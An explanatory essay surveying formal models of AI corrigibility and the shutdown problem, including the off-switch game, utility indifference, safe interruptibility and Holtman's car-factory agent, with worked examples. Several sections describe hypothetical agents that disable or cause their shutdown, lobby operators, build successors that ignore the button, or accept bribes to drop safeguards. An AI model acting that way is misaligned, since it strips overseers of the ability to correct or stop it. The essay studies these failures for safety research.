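# Why formal models of AI corrigibility reach opposite verdicts

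## What is corrigibility, and what are the formal models meant to show?

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists human attempts to correct it, modify it or shut it down. This matters because programmers rarely state a complicated goal correctly at the first attempt. They can stop ordinary software and change it, but a system that could reason about its operators might interfere. Since 2010 computer scientists and philosophers have built small mathematical models to work out when it would, and they have reached opposite verdicts. In some models the machine lets humans keep control of its off switch, while in others it disables the switch, arranges for someone to press it, or builds further machines that ignore it.

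Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion. Most of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies the safety of advanced AI. On their definition a corrigible system does at least four things:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
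3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it rewrites itself or creates new systems, which must be corrigible too.

Corrigibility concerns an agent's incentives as well as its behaviour. Soares and colleagues argue against taking an agent that gains by deceiving its programmers and adding a penalty for deception to its goals, because the agent would still have reason to look for ways of influencing people that the penalty doesn't cover. They consider a design that runs that search faulty even if the search finds nothing. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster because it burns the bread. They want an agent that has no incentive to resist in the first place, so the formal models all examine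 what an agent stands to gain or lose by leaving its off switch alone.

### The shutdown problem

Four features are a lot to put into one model, so Soares and colleagues studied a smaller case, the shutdown problem, in which the only form of correction is a button that stops the agent. They did not plan to fit such buttons to real machines. Switching a system off is the crudest form of correction, but it already creates incentives to obstruct or deceive.

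In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley states the problem in the form that later papers have tended to start from. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) repeats it almost unchanged. The task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The competence requirement rules out the trivial solution of a machine that does nothing. The ban on causing the press is there because an agent that valued shutdown too highly might deliberately do harm to alarm its operators into pressing the button.

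Thornley's problem is narrower than corrigibility. His agent need not let people rewrite it, repair a broken button, or ensure that the machines it builds are also obedient. Soares and colleagues kept the requirement about new machines in their own version of the button problem, and their main proposed solution fails it completely. David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, narrows the problem differently. He considers only cases in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He also drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent about to do great damage perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. Authors who disagree about whether the shutdown problem is hard may therefore be discussing different problems.

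The problem arises when an agent can disable the shutdown code, block access to the button, talk the programmers out of pressing it, or build another agent that has no button. Thornley's example of an agent that poses no difficulty is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which has no information about the people who could shut it down and no means of stopping them.

### Utility, expected utility and preference

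Most of the models describe the machine as an expected utility maximiser. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where each outcome counts in proportion to its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered in any weather, which has utility 5. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry and unencumbered if it does not (utility 10). Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an expected utility maximiser takes the umbrella.

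Now suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 4, 2 and 8 instead. The walker still likes being dry and unencumbered best and being wet least. But taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it. The decision changed because the relative distances between the utilities changed. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, would not have affected it. Similarly, a designer who wants an agent to accept its off switch must do more than rank obedient shutdown above disobedience once someone has pressed the button. The designer must also get the value of shutting down right relative to the value of carrying on.

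Under the theory, an agent can assign high utility to somebody else's welfare, so utility need not be selfish. In the off-switch game, the robot maximises the human's utility and has no interests of its own.

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it sees new evidence, such as the walker's 0.6 for rain before looking out of the window. In the models of deference, the prior is mostly about what humans value, and the evidence is whether the human presses the button.

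Preference is a more basic notion than utility, and some of the later results use it without any numbers. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y. If it also weakly prefers Y to X, it is indifferent between them. For example, an agent might be indifferent between two ten-pound notes, and adding a penny to one would be enough to create a preference. An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it does not rank them at all, and a small improvement to one option need not create a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) mentions a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. That person probably still could not say if one small tomb beside the pyramids were spared. An agent has complete preferences if it has no preferential gaps. Every expected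 utility maximiser has complete preferences because it compares options by their numerical utilities, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

Words such as "prefers" and "knows" can suggest that the agent has more of a mind than the models require. Thornley notes that readers who object to these words can substitute "acts as if it prefers" and "acts as if it knows".

### The informal argument for resisting shutdown

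The argument that a capable machine would resist shutdown predates the formal models and needs little formalism. Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so outcomes in which it is off have very low utility, and any action that makes them less likely raises expected utility. The robot therefore has a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argued that if the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, killing the roboticist also raises expected utility, because nothing in a pure chess utility function counts against murder.

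The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the argument as the instrumental convergence thesis. Some means are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in existence is one such means for any agent whose goal extends into the future. Keeping the same goal is another, and Bostrom thinks it is in a sense more fundamental, since software that can copy itself may have little need to preserve any particular copy. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, would resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

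Soares and colleagues also argue that an agent has no reason to let its programmers change its goal, even if it learns that they meant to give it a different one. The agent still evaluates the proposed change by its current goal, and by that standard the change is a loss.

Many people found the argument for basic AI drives unconvincing. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro complains that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the logic and explain it to friends, while very smart adults kept disputing it and some audience members stood up and shouted. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a chess program searches only among chess moves, and its goal has meaning only within that space. Disabling a power switch is not a chess move, so the program cannot arrive at it, however much computing power it has. This is true of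 chess programs and of MuZero, but the argument assumes an agent that plans over actions in the wider world, to which the objection does not apply.

Thorstad's objection is harder to set aside. An agent may have many goals, and survival can serve one of them without serving all of them taken together. One goal might be to respect human preferences, which could favour accepting shutdown. The instrumental argument therefore needs a premise about what the agent's goals are and how much weight each carries. Omohundro would partly agree. He describes his "drives" as tendencies that operate unless something explicitly contradicts them, and he recommends building machines with cooperative goals. It remains unclear how much must be built into an agent's goals before the tendency to preserve itself disappears. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who has used decision theory to examine the convergence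 thesis, asks the related question of whether agents with randomly selected desires would share means such as self-preservation.

### From argument to model

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned to mathematics because the debate had relied largely on informal arguments. Some people maintained that a machine would never resist being shut down unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself, others cited Omohundro's argument to the contrary, and the two sides had no agreed way to settle the question. In a formal model, each side must state who acts and when, which options are open, what each party believes and what each outcome is worth. One can then calculate the agent's best action, and change a single assumption to see whether the answer changes.

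Utility indifference was the earliest of the three approaches. Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. An AI that stood to lose by the explosion would try to take control of the detonator. Armstrong proposed adding a correction to the AI's utility function so that it expects the same utility whether or not the event that triggers the explosion occurs, and so gains nothing by changing the odds. In 2015, Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, applied a version of this to the shutdown button. Their verdict was mostly unfavourable. The agent shuts down on command, but it will not give up even the smallest amount of utility to keep its successors obedient, and it can have reason to cause the button to be pressed.

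The off-switch game followed in 2016 and 2017. In it, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to a human by proposing an action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot does best to defer when the human is rational and the robot is unsure whether its action would benefit the human.

In 2024 Thornley derived three theorems from general conditions on an agent's preferences, without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. They imply that a useful agent needs fine-grained preferences and some patience, and that an agent with both will often interfere with its shutdown button, either to prevent a press or to cause one, even when doing so leaves it somewhat worse off. Thornley offers the theorems as a guide for designers as well as a warning, since an agent that reliably leaves its button alone must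 violate at least one of the conditions.

Researchers have begun to connect these lines of work. The off-switch game is an assistance game, a type of model in which a machine maximises a human's utility without knowing what that utility is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats the shutdown problem as a special case of such a game. But the verdicts still conflict. Thorstad observes that authors use formal results to argue both that shutdown is a hard problem and that it is not.

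Two theorems about shutdown can have opposite conclusions and both be true, provided that no agent could satisfy the assumptions of both in the same situation. A theorem is a conditional claim that a certain conclusion holds if certain assumptions hold. For example, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees on a flat surface but to more than 180 degrees on a sphere. The proofs about shutdown do not establish which assumptions a given machine satisfies.

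In *The Off-Switch Game*, changing one assumption removes the robot's reason to defer. The robot defers because a rational human pressing the off switch is evidence that the action would have been bad. If the press were instead a chance event with a fixed probability, like a lightning strike, and nothing else changed, waiting for the human would never be better than the better of the robot's other two options, acting at once or switching itself off.

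## Why does the robot in the off-switch game accept being switched off?

A human's decision to press the switch is useful evidence to a robot only if the robot is working for that human and does not already know what the human wants. Both conditions come from a more general model, the assistance game.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot who always receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the human values, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over what those values might be and updates it by watching the human. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward.

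Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour. If the method is used naively, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself. Naive use also assumes that people behave as they would if nobody were watching, so it doesn't allow for a person deliberately teaching the robot. In an assistance game, by contrast, the robot's goal is always to benefit the human, and the human may act in order to inform the robot.

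In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot with no other information would infer from two paperclips only that the human prefers paperclips, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

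In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, presents assistance games as a replacement for what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. He wants machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and which start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. The learning is essential because a machine that could never get more evidence could replace all the objectives it considers possible with their average, and would then behave exactly like a machine with one fixed objective.

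*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train AI assistants. In that method, people rate a system's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely, so the system can gain by fooling the raters. In an assistance game, the robot's score is the human's actual utility, so the robot gains nothing by creating a false impression of success.

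These games are hard to solve, though, because the robot has to plan around everything it might later come to believe. Earlier studies had used fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plans, with more than 10^400 possible houses. The assistant cut a simulated player's building actions from 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from about 71% to 80%. It also learned from corrections. When a person broke one block of a wall that the assistant had built too high, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Computers still can't solve these games exactly in general, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identified a class of games that they can, because one well-chosen move by the human is enough to reveal the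 goal.

### The rules of the off-switch game

The off-switch game is an assistance game small enough to solve by hand. The robot is considering one action, such as booking a hotel, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Switching the robot off is worth 0, so a positive U means the action is better for the human than no action.

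The robot moves first and can act at once, defer or switch itself off. The human and the robot share the following payoffs.

| Robot's move | Human would press the switch | Human would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human's choice affects the payoff only if the robot defers, which means the robot decides whether the human can use the switch. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) that the purpose was to study a system's incentive to bypass oversight, so the model had to include an option with no oversight. "Act at once" therefore covers disabling the switch and any other way of keeping the human from using it.

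Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Acting at once has an expected value of E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs. Switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth E[π(U)U], because the robot obtains U if the human allows the action and 0 otherwise. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

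If Δ is positive, the robot defers. If Δ is negative, the robot acts at once when E[U] is above zero and switches itself off when E[U] is below zero.

### Why a rational human makes deferring the best choice

In the off-switch paper, a rational human allows the action whenever U is at least 0 and presses the switch whenever U is below 0. Theorem 1 states that if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad.

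1. Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the same result as subtracting each in turn and keeping the smaller answer. So Δ is the smaller of E[π(U)U] − E[U], the gain from deferring rather than acting, and E[π(U)U], the gain from deferring rather than switching off. The first of these can be rewritten as E[−U(1 − π(U))].

2. Take the gain over acting. For a rational human, 1 − π(U) equals 1 when U is negative and 0 otherwise, so only the harmful cases remain. The gain is P(U < 0) × E[−U, given U < 0], which is the expected harm that the human prevents. It cannot be negative.

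3. Take the gain over switching off. For a rational human, π(U) equals 1 when U is positive and 0 when U is negative, so only the beneficial cases remain. The gain is P(U > 0) × E[U, given U > 0], which is the expected benefit that the robot would lose by switching itself off. It cannot be negative either.

4. Δ is the smaller of these two gains, so it is at least 0. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, both gains are above 0, and so is Δ.

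The robot defers to the human because deferring gives the human the most utility on average. The proof holds even if the robot thinks there is only a small chance that its action is harmful, because the human will block the action in exactly those cases and allow it in all the others. The robot does not need to value obedience or be rewarded for being off.

Δ measures how strongly the robot prefers to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated it for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Δ rises as the curve gets wider and falls as its centre moves away from zero in either direction. For a curve centred on zero, Δ is about 0.4 times the standard deviation, so it shrinks towards zero as the standard deviation does.

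### The hotel example

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth works through an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Rob, a robot assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely.

The average of the range is 10, so booking without asking is worth 10. Doing nothing is worth 0. If these were Rob's only options, it would book.

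If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, because values above zero make up 60% of the range. If she approves, the booking is worth between 0 and 60, or 30 on average. There is a 40% chance that she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

The proof gives the same answer. If Rob books without asking, there is a 40% chance that Alice dislikes the hotel, and her average loss in that case is 20, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Asking lets her prevent this loss by refusing.

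A pessimistic robot would ask too. If Rob thought the booking was worth between −60 and 40, the average would be −10, and doing nothing would be better than booking without asking. But there would be a 40% chance that Alice wanted the hotel, with an average gain of 20, so asking would be worth 8. By asking, Rob avoids missing a hotel that Alice would have liked.

Neth then makes Rob more confident. The booking is now worth between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants it. Booking without asking is worth 40. If Rob asks, there is a 90% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 0 = 40.5.

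| Rob's belief about the booking | Chance that Alice wants it | Book without asking | Ask first | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | 60% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Between −10 and 90 | 90% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

Asking is still Rob's best choice, as the theorem requires, but its advantage has fallen from 8 to 0.5. The game assumes that being interrupted does not reduce Alice's payoff. If it reduced her payoff by more than 0.5 but less than 8, the confident robot would do better to book without consulting her, while the less confident one would still do better to ask. The theorem guarantees that Δ is not negative, but not that it is large enough for Rob to keep asking after small changes to the game.

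Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limitation of their model, which is that the robot learns about U only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. This could not beat deferring to a perfectly rational human, because deferring already yields the best possible result, U whenever U is positive and 0 whenever it is negative. If the human can make mistakes, however, disabling the switch might do better.

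### What if the robot is certain?

Corollary 1 states that when the robot is certain of what the action is worth, deferring is optimal if and only if the human is rational.

If the robot is certain that the value is u, there is nothing to average over, so the two gains from the first step of the proof become −u(1 − π(u)) and uπ(u). Δ is the smaller of them.

- If u is positive, the first is zero or negative and the second is zero or positive. So Δ = −u(1 − π(u)), which is the loss from the human wrongly blocking a good action.
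- If u is negative, the signs are reversed. So Δ = uπ(u), which is the loss from the human wrongly allowing a bad action.

The formula printed in the off-switch paper appears to have these two cases reversed. As printed, it would make Δ zero or positive whatever the human did, which would contradict the corollary.

Once the cases are in the right order, Δ can never be above zero, and it equals zero only if the human is sure to make the right decision about this action. Suppose Rob is certain that the booking is worth 40 and thinks there is a 5% chance that Alice will refuse it by mistake. Asking is worth 0.95 × 40 = 38 and booking outright is worth 40, so Rob books. If Rob were certain that the booking was worth −40 and thought there was a 5% chance that Alice would approve it by mistake, asking would be worth −2 and switching off would be worth 0, so Rob would switch itself off.

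A robot that is certain what the human wants has no positive reason to defer, even to a perfectly rational human. It expects the human to make the same choice it would have made, so deferring is exactly as good as acting alone, and would be worse if waiting had even a slight disadvantage. This result depends only on the robot's beliefs, so it also holds when the robot is certain but wrong.

The claim that a robot needs uncertainty to defer applies to this game, where the robot cares only about the human's utility from the action. A designer could make a machine accept shutdown in other ways, such as by giving it high utility for being off, but the machine might then try to get itself switched off.

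### How much uncertainty should a designer build in?

If uncertainty makes robots defer, designers might want to make them as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined the drawbacks of this by imagining a designer who programs a robot for a customer the designer has never met. The designer knows how much customers vary, perhaps from market research, and expects the customer to give the robot a rough indication of what the action is worth to them. The accurate level of uncertainty is what remains after the robot combines these two pieces of information by the rules of probability. The designer can push the robot above that level by programming it to treat the customer's indication as less reliable than it is.

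"The Off-Switch Game" calculates the results for normally distributed utilities and errors. The robot's incentive to defer keeps growing as its uncertainty grows. But the average utility it produces for customers is highest when its uncertainty is accurate, and falls as uncertainty rises beyond that level. The decline is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

If the robot has only one possible action and the human is rational, exaggerated uncertainty does no harm, because the robot would defer anyway and the human would decide correctly. But a useful robot must also work out which action to propose. Suppose Rob can choose among fifty hotels and Alice has said she would like to be near the station. If Rob treats her remark as worthless, it has no more reason to propose a hotel near the station than any other. Alice can veto a bad suggestion, but in this game she cannot replace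 it with a better one, so she may end up with no hotel.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which a robot that is too uncertain has a strong incentive to ask but is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also suggest that incentives for oversight will be harder to create as AI systems face more complex decisions. The evidence for this is weaker than for Theorem 1, because it consists of examples calculated with one kind of probability distribution, whereas the theorem holds for any beliefs the robot might have.

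## Why does an agent made indifferent to its shutdown button still misbehave?

The robot in the off-switch game defers because its goal is already to benefit the human. Utility indifference is for agents whose goal may be wrong. It leaves the goal unchanged and alters only what the agent stands to gain or lose from shutdown. Soares and colleagues, who doubted that uncertainty about the goal would be enough to make an agent correctable, studied this approach in detail.

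### Armstrong's correction

Armstrong gives the example of an AI rigged with explosives. Its designers could remove its reason to seize the detonator by making it value being blown up exactly as much as a successful rebellion. But they would need to know how much the AI valued rebellion, and if they could find that out, they would do better to set that value to zero. Armstrong therefore looked for a correction that works without any understanding of the AI's goal.

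He supposed that a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, sets off the explosives. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to that event. In some the explosives go off and in others they do not. The correction changes the utility u of each world with an explosion to

v = u − (average u with an explosion) + (average u without one)

If the AI expects a utility of 100 when it survives and 0 when it is destroyed, the correction adds 100 to every world in which it is destroyed. Both outcomes are then worth 100 on average. Armstrong proved that the probability of an explosion does not affect the AI's decisions before the event.

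He recommended a quantum measurement because its probability stays constant, and in part of his analysis he assumed that the event is independent of everything before it. But an agent's behaviour can affect whether people press a button, and in what circumstances.

### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

Soares and colleagues put the button into a model with three steps. The agent acts, then observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, then acts again. The programmers have written two utility functions. U_N describes the agent's normal task and may contain mistakes, while U_S rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into one utility function that meets five requirements:

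1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises U_N.

The simplest combination gives the agent U_N if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 if it carries on as normal and nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 0.5. The agent could instead interfere with the button, which takes effort and reduces the value of its work to 9.

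| First action | Value if no press | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as normal | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Make a press less likely | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Make a press more likely | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

Preventing the press beats carrying on when 8.1 + 0.1c > 5 + 0.5c, which means c is below 7.75. Causing the press beats carrying on when 0.9 + 0.9c > 5 + 0.5c, which means c is above 10.25. Theorems 1 and 2 show more generally that, whenever such actions exist, the agent will give up some utility to prevent a press if c is low enough, and to cause one if c is high enough. Thornley later found similar incentives in agents that need not maximise expected utility.

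A designer could choose a value of c between 7.75 and 10.25, but this range depends on how much the agent loses by interfering. If it lost 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025. As the loss approaches zero, only c = 10 remains safe, because that value makes shutdown worth exactly as much as carrying on.

Even that value would not stay right for long, because the reward for shutdown has to change with the agent's prospects. If a stroke of luck makes carrying on worth 20, and carrying on while obstructing the button worth 19, then with c still at 10, leaving the button alone is worth 15 and obstructing it is worth 18.1, so the agent would obstruct it.

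### The correction term

Soares and colleagues adapted Armstrong's method to do this. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus a correction f, which depends on its first action, a. They chose f to make the two cases equally good on average:

E[U_N, given no press and a] = E[U_S, given a press and a] + f(a)

Rearranging gives

f(a) = E[U_N, given no press and a] − E[U_S, given a press and a]

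The first term makes up for the work the agent would have done if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts what the agent expects to receive from U_S, so it has no reason to try to get the button pressed.

Under Theorem 3, the agent obeys the button. When it sees a press, it has already taken its first action, so f adds the same amount to every option. The agent therefore does whatever U_S rewards most, which is to shut down.

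Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Expected utility is the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the chance of a press drops out of the calculation, and each action a is worth E[U_N, given no press and a]. In the example above, carrying on is worth 10 and both kinds of interference are worth 9. The agent will not give up any U_N just to change the chance of a press.

Until it observes the button, the agent therefore acts exactly like a U_N maximiser that believes nobody will press it. This is Theorem 5, which also covers the agent's second action if the button isn't pressed. Similarly, Everitt, Lea and Hutter report in their *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) that making an agent indifferent to an event is in a certain sense equivalent to making it act as if the event were certain not to happen. Such an agent doesn't plan for being switched off, even though it doesn't resist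 it.

### Successors that ignore the button

Suppose the agent is starting a construction project and must write software to control the heavy machinery. It can write software that safely halts the machines when someone presses the button, or slightly more efficient software that ignores the button. Under U_N, the efficient version is worth 10.01 and the safe version 10, but U_S assigns −1,000 to a shutdown in which the machines keep running.

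| Software | U_N if no press | U_S if pressed | Correction f | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ignores the button | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the button. The correction subtracts the expected value of U_S, so a loss of 1,000 under U_S raises the agent's compensation by 1,000. By Theorem 6, the agent makes this choice however small the gain under U_N and however large the loss under U_S. The lesson in the online encyclopedia Arbital's article on utility indifference is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

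An agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button has no reason to leave the button in place if removing it brings even a slight benefit. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey considered a simple version of indifference and noted that the agent might find another use for the button's physical parts.

This failure is hard to fix because it follows from the fifth requirement. A true U_N maximiser would choose the software worth 10.01, so an agent that behaves exactly like one must choose it too, but under the fourth requirement it must choose the other. Soares and colleagues concluded that designers must decide how much an agent should give up to keep its creations obedient. There should be a limit, because without one the agent might use up valuable resources checking over and over that it could still shut down.

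### Pressing its own button after bad luck

In another of their examples, the agent is waiting for a coin toss worth 10 under U_N if it lands heads and 0 if tails. It can watch, or it can first build a small mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

Watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The agent values building the arm at its average U_N given that the button stays unpressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so that average is 10 and the agent builds the arm. The coin is still fair, but if it lands tails, the arm presses the button and the correction gives the agent the same utility as if it had landed heads.

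The trick works for any gamble. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning a huge prize could arrange for its button to be pressed whenever it lost, and would then value the gamble as if winning were certain. If it could not reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive after every loss so that people would press the button.

The agent can also have reasons to prevent shutdown. If an arm already existed that pressed the button on heads, the agent would want to remove it. If the programmers were likely to shut the agent down after an event with very high utility under U_N, the agent would have a reason to change their minds. So dropping the ban on causing shutdown, as Thorstad does, would not be enough.

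Soares and colleagues compared this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which values an action by how good the news of it would be, and which the philosopher David Lewis criticised as an irrational policy of "managing the news". They thought the coin-toss problem might be fixable if the agent asked what would happen if the button were left unpressed, instead of what is probably true given that it is unpressed. They were less hopeful about fixing the heavy machinery problem.

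Researchers have since proposed several repairs, but *The Veto Variable* (2026) still treats designing an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. In its example, a warehouse robot earns a modest reward for sorting boxes indoors and a larger one for fetching boxes from outside. Half the time it is raining, so a human shuts the robot down and carries it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it learns that going outside earns the larger reward only half the time, so it stays indoors.

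Orseau and Armstrong wanted the agent to learn what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They modelled an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's behaviour, and called a learning method safely interruptible if any bias from interruptions disappears over time. In their model, pressing the button does not always interrupt the agent, which leaves it enough freedom to explore, but the chance that a press works rises towards 1.

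"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that the standard method Q-learning is already safely interruptible. Q-learning estimates the value of a situation from the best action available in the next one, even if an interruption stops the agent from taking that action. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so forced actions affect its estimates. In one of the paper's examples, the best course of action is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 when at least half of the attempted interruptions succeed, so an agent that takes interruptions into account chooses an alternative worth 1.8. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it learns from the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

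This result about learning covers only part of the shutdown problem. Arbital's article points out that the agents in these proofs do not reason about or modify their own code, and that Q-learning is interruptible because it cannot represent being interrupted. A more general intelligence probably could. Orseau and Armstrong also left open the case of scheduled interruptions. A robot that is switched off at 2 a.m. every night should finish or secure its work beforehand, but theirs learns to act as if it will not be switched off.

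### Holtman's design

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, built a correction for agents that can foresee a button press and change their own reward function. In his example, an agent runs a car factory. Each petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car is always worth 1. People will press the button after six time steps, but in any step the agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a delay.

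Without a correction, the agent lobbies people about whether to press the button. Holtman's correction equals the value, at the moment of the press, of continuing the normal task minus the value of switching to the new one. With this correction, the simulated agent builds petrol cars until people press the button, then builds electric ones, and never lobbies. It also has an incentive to preserve the part of its reward function that governs its behaviour after a press. Holtman argues that this incentive did not appear in the 2015 model partly because the agent's utility function lay outside the simulated world, where nothing could alter it.

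The design still needed additions. The simulated agent would not give up one car to save its electric production line from a future breakdown, because it planned as if petrol production would go on forever. Holtman added a large penalty for any situation in which the agent could no longer do its task after the button press reasonably well. The agent then protected the line. When choosing an assistant to run a second petrol car line, it also picked a stoppable one over an unstoppable one that required the same resources.

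Holtman proved that the agent switches tasks when people press the button and otherwise does its normal work. The case for the remaining requirements depends partly on engineering and on expectations about how advanced agents behave:

- **Leaving the button alone.** In simulations, the agent left the button alone if interfering with it reduced production by 1%, and pressed or disabled it if that raised production by 1%. Designers must therefore make interference costly. The same applies to the coin-toss arm. Holtman's agent judges a gamble by its true odds, but it doesn't mind having an arm attached.
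- **Stoppable assistants.** The reward after a press counts only finished cars, so nothing in it discourages an unstoppable assistant that makes petrol engines. Holtman expects advanced agents to want control over their assistants anyway, because their own plans may change.
- **Keeping the correction.** When a character in the simulation offered the agent six extra petrol cars to remove its correction, it accepted. It refused an offer of four.

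Holtman also found that the minus sign could give the agent an incentive to build a device that would sabotage electric car production if it ever detected the post-press reward function running alone in the agent's memory. The device would never go off in reality, but it would go off in the imagined future that the agent uses to calculate its compensation, making the new task look worse and the compensation larger. Holtman removed the incentive by changing the calculation so that no such device could work in it.

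### What indifference does not secure

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) identified three conditions an agent must meet for a human to be safely in charge of shutting it down. The agent is obedient if it shuts down whenever the human asks. It ensures vigilance if the human asks for shutdown whenever that would be better than letting the agent continue. It is cautious if shutting it down does no harm on average, which rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable. They proved that an agent that meets all three conditions never leaves the human worse off on average than a chosen neutral level.

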